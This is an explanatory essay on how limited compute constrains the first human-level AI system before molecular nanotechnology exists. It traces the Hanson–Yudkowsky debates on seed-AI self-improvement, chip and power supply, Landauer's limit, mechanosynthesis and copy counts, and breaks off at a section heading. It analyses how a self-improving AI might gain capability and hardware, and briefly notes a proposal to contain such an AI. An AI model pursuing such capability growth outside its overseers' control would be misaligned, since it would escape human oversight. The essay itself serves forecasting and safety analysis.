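# How computing power limits early AI before molecular nanotechnology, and what doubling the first system's hardware changes

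## The question and where it came from

Computing power, or compute, is the amount of arithmetic that a set of computers can do. Engineers measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), or in operations per second (FLOP/s) when they mean a machine's speed. Every AI system needs compute for training and then for running, and the supply depends on how many chips factories make and how much electricity is available to power them. The first AI able to do most intellectual work about as well as skilled people would face the same limits and would run on whatever chips its owners already had.

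Such a system could do AI research, so it could work on improving itself. The question is what would change if its hardware were fixed and someone then gave it a second, identical machine.

The obvious expectation is that doubling the first AI system's hardware would make it improve twice as fast. The essay *Why AI may not foom* ("foom" is slang for very sudden self-improvement) gives the simplest argument for this. Hardware that runs twice as fast should find upgrades twice as fast, and twice as much hardware should do the same if the search for upgrades splits perfectly between the machines. The essay treats perfect splitting as a reasonable approximation. The conclusion about adding hardware depends heavily on this assumption, which people were debating long before anyone had a system to test it on.

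### Training, running and copying

A present-day AI model consists mostly of weights, a very long list of numbers that determine how the program turns an input into an output. To train the model, computers run it on an enormous number of examples and adjust the weights a little each time to reduce its errors. If the model gives "mat" a low probability after "the cat sat on the", the training program adjusts the weights so that "mat" gets a higher probability next time.

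Inference means running the finished model. When someone asks for a translation of a letter, the computers use the weights to produce one, without changing the weights. A copy is one running instance of the model. Ten copies can use the same weights to do ten different jobs, with one looking for a bug while another reads chemistry papers.

Training an AI system takes far more computing power than running one copy of it. The research organisation Forethought concludes in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that anyone with enough computing power to train a leading system today has enough to run hundreds of thousands of copies of it.

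Takeoff is the passage from AI of roughly human ability to AI far beyond it, and its speed is measured by how long this takes. If a system matches a good engineer in January and outclasses the whole profession by March, takeoff took two months. The term was already in use by 1996, when Hanson (1996) pointed out in *Re: What is Intelligence?* that half a century of computers had produced plenty of feedback but no takeoff.

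### Seed AI on the Extropians list

That message went to the Extropians mailing list, an email forum for people who expected technology to transform the human condition. Robin Hanson, an economist, argued there mainly with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught programmer who was still in his teens when the argument began. Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

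In November 1996 Hanson raised a doubt that persists. Smarter beings may be better at making still smarter ones, but the job may also get harder, perhaps so fast that each step takes longer than the last. In reply, Yudkowsky (1996), in *Re: extropians-digest*, argued from hardware that computer power doubles every two years, and that once computers do the research, it doubles every two years of *their* time. Each doubling then takes half as long as the one before, so the total time is 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years, after which computer power is infinite.

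Twelve days later Yudkowsky (1996), in *Nanotechnology: Just the beginning*, put numbers on a version of the argument with eighteen-month doublings. He estimated the brain at 10^17 operations per second and the computers of the day at 10^12, and got a date of about 2025. The arithmetic holds up, because a factor of 100,000 takes between 16 and 17 doublings, or 25 years, and the shrinking doublings after that add three more. In the same message he called the argument "totally implausible". Hanson (1998), in *Singularity: The Moore's Law Argument*, objected that doubling the number of people in computer research would hardly double the rate of progress. Yudkowsky (1998), replying under the same heading, agreed that the scenario only illustrated positive feedback. He had no grounds for assuming that the doublings would continue forever.

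His serious argument held the hardware fixed. It concerned a seed AI, which Yudkowsky (1999), in *Re: Is an SI possible with todays hardware?*, defined as something a lot dumber than a human but able to improve both itself and its ability to improve itself. Yudkowsky (1998), in *Singularity Analysis*, described its progress with three quantities: power (raw computing speed), efficiency (how much intelligence the code gets out of a given amount of power) and intelligence. In the short term, power is constant or has a ceiling. It rises steeply only once the AI can design better circuits or help with nanotechnology, which might build computers without chip factories. Until then, the AI progresses by writing more efficient code, which makes it smarter on the same machine and so able to improve the code further. The process stalls if a gain isn't large enough to produce the next one.

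Yudkowsky sketched two cases that differ in how much extra hardware would matter. In one, the first seed AI is so inefficient that it needs a hundred times the power of a human brain. Once its code becomes as efficient as the brain's, it needs only 1% of the machine to match its old intelligence, and the other 99% is free, so a second machine would be nearly superfluous. In the other case, human programmers do well, and the AI reaches human ability on a tenth of the brain's power, with no capacity to spare. In *Human AI to superhuman*, the extract he posted to the list on 7 September, Yudkowsky (1998) allowed that such a system might stay at the human level for years, through "two or three additional doublings of power", though he thought ten years was the limit. A second machine provides only one doubling, so it might not be enough to move the AI past the human level, even when hardware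 is what it lacks.

Hanson (1998) replied the next day in *Re: Human AI to superhuman*. He asked what the prediction rested on, if not on earlier cases of growing intelligence, and drew three lessons from those cases. People make the easy improvements first, which offsets their growing skill. Growth is social, with a whole economy improving together. Big, easy wins are rare, so most progress comes from many small ones. He asked why an isolated machine should find a long run of big wins when nobody else had.

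Yudkowsky (1998) replied the same day that nature contains no example of a mind that redesigns itself, so the old cases do not apply. He expected sharp jumps separated by stalls, and wrote, "Slow improvements only occur due to human intervention or added power." The second machine belongs to the slow stretches, the "long period" of adding computers and fiddling with code that he expected before the decisive breakthrough.

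Two days later, Hanson (1998), in *Singularity: Human AI to superhuman*, proposed a test. If AI owed its progress to half a dozen great insights, someone could write them on a page, and anyone who read it would be nearly as good as an expert. Yudkowsky (1998) replied by writing the page, with a sentence for each of five AI programs or methods, and remarked that general relativity fits into two sentences that take years to understand. That is a fair reply to the test, but it concedes that understanding such insights can take years. Hanson's other point was stronger. The sharp breaks in human history were changes in the rate of growth, never sudden jumps in level. For example, the number of Cro-Magnons did not multiply a hundredfold in a few years.

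By the end of the month they had got as far as equations. In a message that Yudkowsky (1998), in *Fwd: AI big wins*, forwarded to the list, Hanson writes P for power, O for the optimisation of the code and I for intelligence. An AI that puts all its effort into one of them raises it at a rate that depends on all three:

- P′ = A(P, O, I)
- O′ = B(P, O, I)
- I′ = C(P, O, I)

Yudkowsky accepted this and set A to zero because he doubted that an early AI could do chip research. With P constant, the AI improves in steps of size C(P, O, I), each starting from the higher I that the last one produced. The AI stalls if these steps add up to little. He guessed that they would add up to a lot, and that an AI with P fixed at 10^13 operations per second (a ten-thousandth of his figure for the brain two years earlier) would improve enough to invent nanotechnology.

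A second machine appears in these equations as a single outside change, from P to 2P. Its effect depends on the shapes of B and C, for which neither man had any measurements. Yudkowsky offered a general reason for expecting jumps. He argued that when progress depends on the level already reached, the curve is either flat or sharp for any reasonable dependence. That claim is too strong. If the rate of progress grows as the square root of the level, the level grows as the square of the time, so the curve is neither flat nor sharp.

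Jeff Davis, another member of the list, put the case for a hardware ceiling most plainly in August 1999. He argued that if a machine is just big enough for the first version of the AI, and the hundredth version has to run on the same machine, better code can produce a substantial jump but not an unlimited one. Yudkowsky (1999), in *Re: IA vs. AI*, fell back on the argument that the first version would be clumsy. Its code would be so wasteful that the same hardware should be enough for a mind somewhat beyond the human, though he would not vouch for superintelligence. Davis also proposed keeping the AI contained, adjusting it until it seemed reliable, and only then giving it more hardware, while watching for signs of "attitude".

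### A plan that needed a supercomputer

Yudkowsky meant to build the AI himself. *RE: Eliezer's Seed AI concept* (Brown, 1999) quotes his June 1999 list of what he needed, which began with "massive hardware". *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999) set out a programme to finish the AI between 2005 and 2010. He feared that nanotechnological weapons would destroy humanity, so he thought AI had to come first. At the then-current rate of progress, he put even odds on nanotechnology by 2010 or sooner, and gave 2020 for AI.

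The plan allows for three possibilities with hardware. The right machine might already be in the institute's basement. It might be available to rent, at a couple of million dollars for a few days. Or it might not exist, in which case the team would try the best computer available, fail, and go back to research until a much better one came along. In April 2000 Billy Brown, the same correspondent, asked what use a human-level AI would be if it ran a million times slower than a person. Yudkowsky (2000) replied in *Re: Hofstadter Symposium* that it would be very useful. It could slowly rewrite its own code, and it would run faster on next year's hardware. It might also persuade IBM or some other funder to buy a lot more of this year's hardware, which is how the first machine's success could lead to a second machine.

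### From one machine to a data centre

The nanotechnology Yudkowsky feared has not arrived, and AI has come a long way without it, by a route he did not plan for. His seed AI was a hand-written program that could read and rewrite its own source code, whereas the leading systems of 2026 get their abilities from training. To build a better successor, such a system has to propose a change, test it on smaller models and then train new weights. The testing and training use the same kind of chips that the system runs on. Hanson (1996) said in *Re: Darwinian Extropy* that good ideas are plentiful and that the big expense is the "grunge work" of trying them out, a view that has held up well.

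The leading systems also now occupy data centres full of chips and run as many copies at once, so "the first machine" has to mean a set of machines, and adding a second means adding an equal set. In 1998 Yudkowsky thought it implausible that anyone would have the computing power to run a thousand evolving seed AIs before having enough to build one that improved itself. Because training takes so much more computing power than running, whoever can build such a system today can also run many thousands of copies of it, though these would be identical rather than the breeding population he had in mind.

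Hanson modeled progress on a society, whereas Yudkowsky (1998), in *Re: AI big wins*, called an AI "a single person". He asked readers to imagine a world in which all physicists had the same brainpower. None would reach Newton's theory of gravitation until all had Newton's brainpower, and they would then be stuck until all had Einstein's. Copies of an AI that share weights complicate this disagreement because they are as numerous as a society but nearly as uniform as Yudkowsky's physicists. Doubling the hardware can double the number of copies without adding one that is cleverer than the rest.

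The underlying dispute has not changed since 1996. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, recast it as a question about returns on investment. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* weighs the feedback from AI doing AI research against the diminishing returns as researchers use up the easy improvements. Doubling the hardware affects both the feedback and the diminishing returns, in ways that depend on how the owners use the new machines.

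They have four main options. They can run a replica that repeats the first system's work, as a spare or a check. They can run more copies of the same model as extra workers, each with its own task. They can join the two sets into one larger system, hoping it will think better and not just faster. Yudkowsky asked for "scalable software" with that property in 1999, in a passage that Brown also quotes. Finally, they can keep the number of AI researchers the same and use the new chips for experiments, so that they can test their backlog of ideas sooner.

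## What molecular nanotechnology would change, and the limits that hold without it

Molecular nanotechnology is a hypothetical kind of manufacturing in which machines carry reactive molecules to chosen points on a workpiece and press them into place, so that each atom bonds where the design puts it. Chemists call this mechanosynthesis. The machines must also be able to build copies of themselves. Some laboratory microscopes can position single atoms, but they can't copy themselves, and nobody has built a machine that can do both.

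Chip factories already work at the scale of nanometres, but they don't control where each atom goes. They project patterns of light onto a silicon wafer, then etch away or deposit material across the whole surface at once. Living cells come closer to molecular nanotechnology. A ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins, joins amino acids in the order set by genetic instructions, and some bacteria copy themselves within hours. But the ribosome depends on random motion in water to bring it amino acids, uses only about twenty kinds of them, and makes mostly soft products. In *Nanosystems* (1992), the engineer Eric Drexler analysed machines that would use stiff, diamond-like parts and make things that cells cannot, including computers.

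### Factories that copy themselves

Phoenix (2003) calculated in *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory* that one fabricator building atom by atom, at a million atoms per second, would need more than a billion years to make a gram of product. A useful factory therefore needs an enormous number of fabricators, and the only plausible way to get them is for fabricators to build more fabricators.

*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) describes a factory that Drexler designed on paper. It weighs about a kilogram and takes in small organic molecules dissolved in a liquid. Its machinery sorts the molecules and joins them into tiny blocks, which larger machines join into bigger ones, through ten stages in all. The factory makes about a kilogram of finished product an hour, so if it can make all of its own parts, it can copy itself in about an hour. Thirty doublings would turn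 one kilogram of factory into a million tonnes in little more than a day, but limits on raw material, power and heat removal would slow the growth before then.

The products would also be cheap. Freitas and Merkle expect basic production costs to fall to roughly the price of the raw materials, which they put at 10 to 50 cents a kilogram. The Foresight Institute, a non-profit organisation that promotes nanotechnology, concluded that computers would become thousands of times more powerful and thousands of times cheaper, and that AI running on them would design the next products, so each technology would speed up the other. The effect of giving the first system a second set of machines would then matter only briefly, because that set could be made cheaply in about an hour, and a third and fourth could follow the same afternoon.

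### Computers made of sliding rods

Drexler's best-known computer design is mechanical. Rods about a nanometre wide slide past each other at right angles, and a knob on one rod either blocks another rod or lets it move. Blocked and free rods represent the two logical values, which is enough to build any logic circuit. According to Freitas (1999) in *Nanomedicine, Volume I*, the benchmark machine has a million logic gates and ten thousand one-bit registers in a cube 400 nanometres across, and does about a billion operations per second on 60 billionths of a watt.

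That works out at a little over 10^16 operations per second for each watt. *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems* (Rintamaki, 2024) reproduces the list of capabilities that opens Drexler's book. The list includes the same figure, along with a coolant that could carry about 100 kilowatts of heat out of a cubic centimetre. Multiplying the two gives 10^21 instructions per second in a cubic centimetre. An Nvidia H100, the AI chip that analysts use as a unit of computing power, does about 10^15 operations per second, so a cubic centimetre of Drexler's machine would match a million of them. The comparison is crude because an instruction on Drexler's machine and an arithmetic operation on an AI chip are different amounts of work, but even if it overstates the machine's advantage by a factor of a hundred, a cubic centimetre would still match ten thousand H100s.

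Drexler chose rods because mechanical parts are easier to model, not because they are fast. Freitas points out that electronic devices of the same size might switch a thousand to ten thousand times faster, because electrons are much lighter than atomic nuclei. Drexler's figures are therefore a cautious estimate of what molecular manufacturing could produce, if it can produce such devices at all. Rintamaki finds that the mathematics holds up well enough to be interesting, though perhaps not at the speeds and strengths in Drexler's book, and that very few experiments have tested it.

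### Chips, memory and packaging

Without molecular nanotechnology, adding compute means getting more chips from the existing industry, which has a separate queue at each stage of production. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *How AI Chips Are Made* divides production into design, fabrication and packaging, after which other firms assemble the chips into servers.

A single company in Taiwan makes nearly all of the world's AI chips, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. Making more chips eventually requires more factories, and Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) estimates that a new factory of any kind takes one to two years to build. Building one in weeks would be about fifty times faster, but it would cost far more and probably require new technology.

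Memory is currently scarcer than processors. An AI chip needs high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and supply data fast enough to keep it busy. It also needs advanced packaging, the process that mounts the processor and the stacks on a shared base. Epoch AI found that the four largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used more than 90% of the world's supply of both in 2025, but only about 12% of the most advanced processor manufacturing. AI companies can get more processors by outbidding phone and laptop makers for factory time. They can't do the same for high-bandwidth memory, because they already buy almost all of it. In *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer*, Epoch AI expects the memory shortage to last through 2027. All three major suppliers have effectively sold out, and large customers have reportedly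 offered to pay for one supplier's new production lines, including the lithography machines.

Even so, supply is growing quickly. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's stock of AI chips in January 2026 at the equivalent of more than 15 million H100s, which Epoch AI estimates was triple the stock a year earlier. By November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, computing capacity had grown 2.6 times in a year, which would bring the stock to around 40 million by the end of 2026. Google's in-house chips alone added the equivalent of 2 million H100s in the third quarter. The capacity sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. Epoch AI notes that growth was faster in 2023, at roughly six times a year.

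Drexler's factory would double itself in an hour, but the chip industry, even with record spending on data centres, needs most of a year to double the world's AI hardware. Owners of a first system who want to double its hardware sooner than that have to buy or rent machines that others are already using. One company may manage this, but it would not increase the world's total hardware.

### Electricity

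The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported in January 2026 that the 15 million H100-equivalents need more than 10 gigawatts, roughly twice what New York City uses. Epoch AI puts New York State's peak demand at 31 gigawatts. Taken at face value, Drexler's figures imply that rod logic with the volume of fifteen sugar lumps could do the same computing on 1.5 megawatts.

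AI still uses a small share of the world's electricity. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) estimated that AI chips used between 0.1% and 0.3%. Supplying a large data centre is harder, because it needs its power in one place and somebody has to build the power stations and lines. Builders have kept up so far. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record power capacity of a single data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024.

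### The Landauer limit

A chip that did more operations per joule would ease the shortage of electricity, but physics limits how efficient chips can get. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, showed that erasing one bit of information must release a minimum amount of heat.

One of Drexler's registers shows why. It stores a bit as the position of a small ball in a box, on the left for 0 and on the right for 1. To erase the bit, the machine lowers a barrier in the middle, so that the ball wanders through the whole box, and then a rod pushes it back into the left half. The wandering ball behaves like a gas with a single particle. Its pressure is kT/V, where T is the absolute temperature, V is the volume of the box and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin. Squeezing the ball from volume V into volume V/2 takes work:

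E = kT ln 2

At room temperature (300 kelvin), the minimum energy needed to erase one bit is 1.38 × 10^-23 × 300 × 0.693, or about 2.9 × 10^-21 joules. One joule can erase at most about 3 × 10^20 bits. A better design cannot avoid this energy use, because erasure turns two possible states into one, and the lost uncertainty has to reappear as disorder elsewhere, in this case as heat.

Forethought converts this into a limit on arithmetic. An operation that turns two 8-bit numbers into one 8-bit number loses eight bits. Allowing ten bits, to cover the intermediate steps, gives a limit of 3 × 10^19 operations per joule. Current chips manage about 10^13, which is about three million times less efficient than the limit.

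Today's kind of chip cannot cover most of that distance. Forethought cites an Epoch AI estimate that such chips could improve about 200-fold, to around 2 × 10^15 operations per joule. Drexler's rods, at 10^16, would be only about five times better than that. Conventional chips were much further behind when he published. If they do reach their practical limit, molecular nanotechnology will offer less through energy efficiency than through the speed at which its factories can make more computers.

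Landauer's limit applies only to erasing information, so a computer that keeps its information can use less energy than the limit. In the benchmark machine, each gate loses about 1.3 × 10^-23 joules per cycle, some two hundred times less than kT ln 2, because the rods slide back to where they started and no bit is erased. Resetting a register does erase a bit, so it uses the full kT ln 2. If all ten thousand registers reset a billion times a second, they account for about 30 of the machine's 60 billionths of a watt. Freitas reports Ralph Merkle's suggestion that nearly reversible logic could cut the energy per instruction at least a hundredfold, but with a slower clock. That trade would make sense for someone who can make as many chips as they like, but not for someone short of them.

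### How much room is left

A research note that Forethought describes as rough estimates how far each source of computing power could grow before reaching physical limits. It measures this growth in effective compute, the amount of today's computing that would give the same result.

| Source of growth | Possible increase | What the estimate rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Software | about 10^12 times | efficiency of human learning, plus possible improvements on it |
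| Chip technology | about 10^2 times with present kinds of chip, 10^6 in all | the Landauer limit |
| Chip production | about 10^5 times on Earth, a further 10^9 with the Sun's whole output | available energy |

AI's share of the world's electricity could rise about 100 times, to between 10% and 30%, and solar power on Earth could raise the total energy supply about 3,000 times. Multiplying these gives the production figure, a factor of 300,000.

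The software figure is much less certain. Forethought estimates that a human lifetime of learning takes 10^24 operations, and compares this with a hypothetical future model trained on 10^29. If each operation is equally useful, the model learns 10^5 times less efficiently than a person. Forethought then adds another factor of 10^4 to 10^10, because a brain learns from poor material, spends little of its life studying and was produced by blind evolutionary search. The midpoint of the combined range is 10^12, but the larger factor in it rests on a judgement about how much better than a brain a learning system could be. Even if the figure is a million times too high, software could still improve a million times over without any new factories. A shortage of chips would affect how quickly anyone could find those improvements, but would not reduce how much improvement is possible.

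*The Industrial Explosion* considers how quickly the physical limits could move once AI does the thinking. It divides industrial growth into three stages, with nanotechnology last. In the first stage, AI directs human workers, who might wear phones with cameras and microphones so that it can follow their work and advise them. Better methods might raise physical output about tenfold. In the second, robots replace the workers, and robot factories build more robot factories. Forethought estimates that the number of robots would at first double in about a year. It bases this partly on American manufacturers, which each year produce goods worth about half of their buildings and machines, so the sector could duplicate its equipment in two years. Forethought expects round-the-clock work and clever management to shorten that. The doublings speed up as robots become cheaper to make.

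Nanotechnology comes at the end of this process because small things are quicker to build. Forethought bases its top speed on animals, which have to grow a brain as well as a body. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks, so Forethought expects doublings in days or weeks, compared with an hour for Drexler's factory. The two figures aren't directly comparable because Drexler's factory copies only itself, from prepared chemicals, whereas Forethought's machines have to be able to rebuild a whole economy. Even at the slower pace, chips and power stations would stop being scarce within months.

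### Could an early AI get there quickly?

The limits on computing power might matter only briefly if the first system could design molecular nanotechnology soon after it starts work, as Yudkowsky guessed in 1998. Laboratories have taken the first step toward that technology, so it is clearer now how much work the system would have to do.

*Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (Cowie, Deimert and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at CBN Nano Technologies in Ottawa placed pairs of carbon atoms at chosen points on a silicon surface. They worked at four degrees above absolute zero, using a microscope that detects atoms by the tiny current that crosses a gap. They scattered tall molecules, each holding a carbon pair under an iodine cap, over a flat piece of silicon, and built on a second piece coated with hydrogen. For each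 placement, they knocked two hydrogen atoms off the building site to leave two open bonds, removed the iodine cap, lined up the molecule and switched off the voltage. Then they brought the surfaces together in steps of 50 trillionths of a metre, withdrawing and taking a picture after each step, until a picture showed that the carbon had transferred.

This worked in 184 of 197 attempts, or 93%. The largest pattern contained eighteen carbon atoms. The team also attached carbon pairs to pairs already in place, which made chains of four atoms. Building two such chains side by side takes four placements, with success rates of 93%, 97%, 92% and 84%, so about 70% of attempts at the eight-atom structure should succeed. Drexler had in mind arms that perform a million operations a second and make one mistake in a trillion operations.

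The experiment settles part of an old argument. The chemist Richard Smalley held that atoms would stick to the tool that carried them, an objection he called "sticky fingers". In the Ottawa experiment, a bond to germanium attached the carbon pair to the tool. When the surfaces separated, that bond usually broke and the new one held, so the tool released the carbon. But mechanosynthesis is the first of five milestones that Rintamaki lists. The next four are a three-dimensional structure, a motor, an assembler (a machine that can build others) and an object large enough to see. One of Drexler's assembler arms contains four million atoms.

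The first argument against a quick leap is that simulating molecules takes a lot of computing. Coupled cluster, the method chemists trust most for small molecules, takes time that grows roughly as the seventh power of the number of electrons, so a molecule twice as large takes 128 times as long. Doubling the computers would therefore let an AI simulate a molecule only about 10% larger in the same time, since 2^(1/7) is about 1.1. With density functional theory, a faster method, the time grows roughly as the cube, and doubling the computers allows a molecule about 26% larger. But its standard forms deal poorly with the weak attraction between neighbouring surfaces, which matters a great deal in a machine whose parts slide past each other. Simulating motion takes even more computing, because the simulation has to advance in steps of about a millionth of a billionth of a second. One of Drexler's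 arms makes a million movements a second, and simulating a single movement would take a billion steps.

Someone also has to check the results. Chemists learn which approximations to trust by comparing them with measurements, and hardly any measurements exist for mechanosynthesis. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, learned from well over a hundred thousand structures that biologists had measured over decades. It is the usual counterexample because it succeeded although nobody could simulate the folding of a typical protein from first principles. By comparison, the build sequence in the Ottawa paper adds up to 351 recorded attempts.

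Defenders of the quick leap to molecular nanotechnology reply that it doesn't require an exact simulation of everything. Chemists already use shortcuts that ignore the interactions between distant electrons, so the computation needed grows much more slowly with the size of the system. The Ottawa team combined density functional theory with a faster, more approximate quantum method in the same simulation, so that the more demanding calculation did not have to cover every atom. An AI could discover better shortcuts. It could also design parts so thick and stiff that small errors in the predicted chemistry would not affect how they move.

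This is a good answer to the claim that simulation makes the problem impossible, but laboratory work is still needed. The Ottawa simulations explain how the carbon moves across, and the simulated images agree well with the real ones. Yet in nine of the 351 attempts the tool pulled a hydrogen atom off the surface instead. Cowie and colleagues suggest several possible causes (a flexible tool, quantum tunnelling, imperfect aim) but cannot say which was responsible. An AI would face similar questions at every new step, and the natural way to settle them is to try again with the microscope.

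History also suggests years of work, though less strongly than it seems to. Freitas and Merkle published calculations for a set of carbon-placing tools in 2008 and co-wrote the Ottawa paper eighteen years later. But Rintamaki describes a field with little money, a poor reputation and hardly anyone doing experiments. A well-funded AI project could go much faster once it had hundreds of microscopes.

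The other way around the problem is through biology. Rintamaki distinguishes the microscope route from one in which proteins assemble themselves into molecular machines in liquid, and says these soft machines might help build the stiff ones. The last part of Drexler's book covers paths of this sort, which start with simple systems in solution and later move to sealed, dry chambers and diamond-like materials. An AI that took this route could order DNA from existing suppliers, have cells make its proteins and learn from measurements biologists have already collected. It would avoid the hardest simulations at the start, but it would still have to build and test several generations of machines, and only the last could make Drexler's computers.

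An AI of roughly human ability, even one that thinks very fast, therefore seems more likely to need years than months to develop molecular nanotechnology. Forethought says that growth could be faster if AI develops advanced nanotechnology before the robot factories have spread. Until somebody develops it, the first system will have to run on ordinary chips. A second set of computers would not bring nanotechnology much closer, because it would add no microscopes and only slightly increase the size of molecule that the AI can simulate.

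## How much hardware the first system needs and how many copies it can run

The number of copies the first system's owners can run depends on how many chips they have and how much computing each copy needs. Older estimates of the computing per copy are based on how fast a computer would have to be to match the human brain, while newer ones are based on how much arithmetic existing AI models do.

### Starting from the brain

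In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that matching the brain would take about 10^14 instructions per second. He started with the retina, the nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because engineers had already written programs that did a similar job. A retina detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching a retina would take a billion instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large, which gives the 10^14 figure. Moravec expected machines that fast to cost about $1,000 at some point in the 2020s.

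Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue ran at the equivalent of 3 × 10^12 instructions per second, a thirtieth of his estimate, and Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply about that fraction of his brainpower to chess. He had no separate evidence for the fraction, so the check adds little support for the estimate.

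For *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts and compared four estimation methods. The one he trusted most counts signals crossing synapses, the junctions between neurons. He estimated 10^13 to 10^15 signals per second and allowed 1 to 100 floating-point operations (FLOP) for each, which gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. He concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the brain, and gave less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is needed. Both judgments assume that the right software exists and that the computer has enough memory and can read it quickly enough.

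The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes made the boldest of these estimates in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023). He gave a 75% chance that one high-end gaming PC of January 2023, with an Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics card, could run an AI as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann at human speed. His estimate allows three years of improvement after the method becomes widely known, so it assumes mature software and does not directly apply to the first system. Forecasters on the website Metaculus, asked how much computing power would be needed five years after a first demonstration, gave a median of 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s, several thousand times what the card can do.

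Byrnes takes the low end of Carlsmith's range, about 10^14 FLOP/s, and regards even that as generous, because a computer doesn't have to imitate neurons to do what neurons do. He illustrates this with the Super Nintendo, a 1990 games console that ran at 3 megahertz. A programmer struggled to reproduce its behaviour perfectly in real time on a 3-gigahertz PC, which had a thousand times the console's clock speed. In the 1990s, emulators that only had to play the games well ran on 25-megahertz PCs.

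The same distinction shows why an argument from January 2014 was wrong. *The first AI probably won't be very smart* argued that an early AI would think 2,400 times more slowly than a person, because a supercomputer had taken 40 minutes to simulate one second of brain activity. Commenters replied that simulating a brain takes far more computing than running the same algorithms directly. AI has since developed without brain simulation, and language models write faster than people.

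Memory is a harder problem for Byrnes. He guessed that an adult brain stores no more than about 10 gigabytes of knowledge. The RTX 4090 reads 1,000 gigabytes per second from its memory, so it could read all of that knowledge 100 times a second. The researcher Jacob Cannell objected that a brain-like network has about 10^14 synapses, and the chip would have to fetch the value of each one. At one byte per synapse, reading them all once a second would take 100 such cards. Cannell thought compressing the network into 10 gigabytes wouldn't help, because a compressed network takes more computing to use. Byrnes replied with a rough estimate that GPT-3, a 2020 language model that stores its knowledge compactly, does about ten times as much thinking per operation as the brain.

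In 2024 Byrnes raised his limit to 100 gigabytes, partly because of Kim Peek, who had reportedly memorised 9,000 books. He kept the 75% figure, saying he had already allowed for errors of that size. But the card has only 24 gigabytes of memory, so an AI near the new limit would not fit on it.

### Starting from existing models

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it does one multiplication and one addition for each active parameter, meaning each weight it uses for that token. A model with P active parameters therefore does about 2P operations per token.

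Many large models divide their parameters into groups called experts and use only a few experts for each token, which amounts to a few per cent of the parameters. *Kimi K2* (2025), by the Kimi Team at the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes a model with a trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active. The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage* gives DeepSeek's V4-Pro 1.6 trillion parameters, with 49 billion active. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) announced a successor to K2 with 2.8 trillion parameters, and Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* puts the active number at 104 billion. OpenAI doesn't publish such figures, but Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025), in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, estimated that GPT-5 has between 50 and 300 billion active parameters.

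A copy of Kimi K3 that writes 50 tokens a second does about 10^13 operations per second (2 × 104 billion active parameters × 50 tokens). That is a tenth of Moravec's figure for the brain and a hundredth of Carlsmith's. An RTX 4090 can do 8.3 × 10^13 operations per second, which is fast enough for eight copies, but it doesn't have enough memory to hold even one. Kimi K3's weights take up about 1.4 terabytes even at half a byte each, so storing them would take about sixty of these cards.

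Moravec was roughly right about the price and speed of computers in the 2020s, but wrong about their memory. He expected a machine to have about a megabyte of memory for every million instructions per second, as computers had throughout their history, which would give a brain-sized machine 100 terabytes. The RTX 4090 has nearly the speed of that machine but only about one four-thousandth of its memory. Cannell's emphasis on memory also looks right for the models of 2026. Byrnes could still be right about mature software, because smaller models keep catching up with older, larger ones.

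Existing models are the better guide to the first system if it resembles them. This assumes that its size and speed will be similar and that its tokens correspond to useful work. Denain and colleagues put human thought at about 380 words a minute, or eight tokens a second, so a copy that writes 50 tokens a second produces words about six times as fast as a person thinks them, though that doesn't make it six times as productive.

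### From a training run to a number of copies

Training a model takes about three times as many operations per token as running it, because the computers must also calculate how to adjust each weight, which takes about twice as many operations as processing the token. For a model with P weights, training on D tokens therefore takes about 6PD operations, while running the finished model takes 2P operations for each token it writes.

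Dividing 6PD by 2P gives 3D. If the chips work as efficiently in inference as they did in training, the training cluster can generate 3D tokens in the time that training took. If training took T seconds and each copy writes s tokens a second, the number of copies is:

N = 3D / (T × s)

The number of copies the training hardware can run does not depend on the model's size, because a model twice as large needs twice the hardware both to train in the same time and to run each copy.

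Training a model with 200 billion active parameters on 50 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^25 operations. If the training takes 100 days, the same chips could generate 150 trillion tokens in another 100 days, or about 17 million tokens a second. That is enough to run about 350,000 copies at 50 tokens a second each.

Published training figures give similar numbers. *Kimi K2* reports 15.5 trillion training tokens, which works out to about 110,000 copies if training took 100 days. *DeepSeek V4 Pro* reports 33 trillion for V4-Pro, or about 230,000 copies on the same assumption.

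Chips usually do less useful arithmetic per second in inference than in training. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the scenario *AI 2027*, assumes that chips achieve about 40% of their maximum speed in training and 10% when serving customers. At that ratio, the cluster can run about 87,000 copies instead of 350,000. If inference is only a tenth as efficient as training, it can run 35,000.

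### Why many copies cost little more than one

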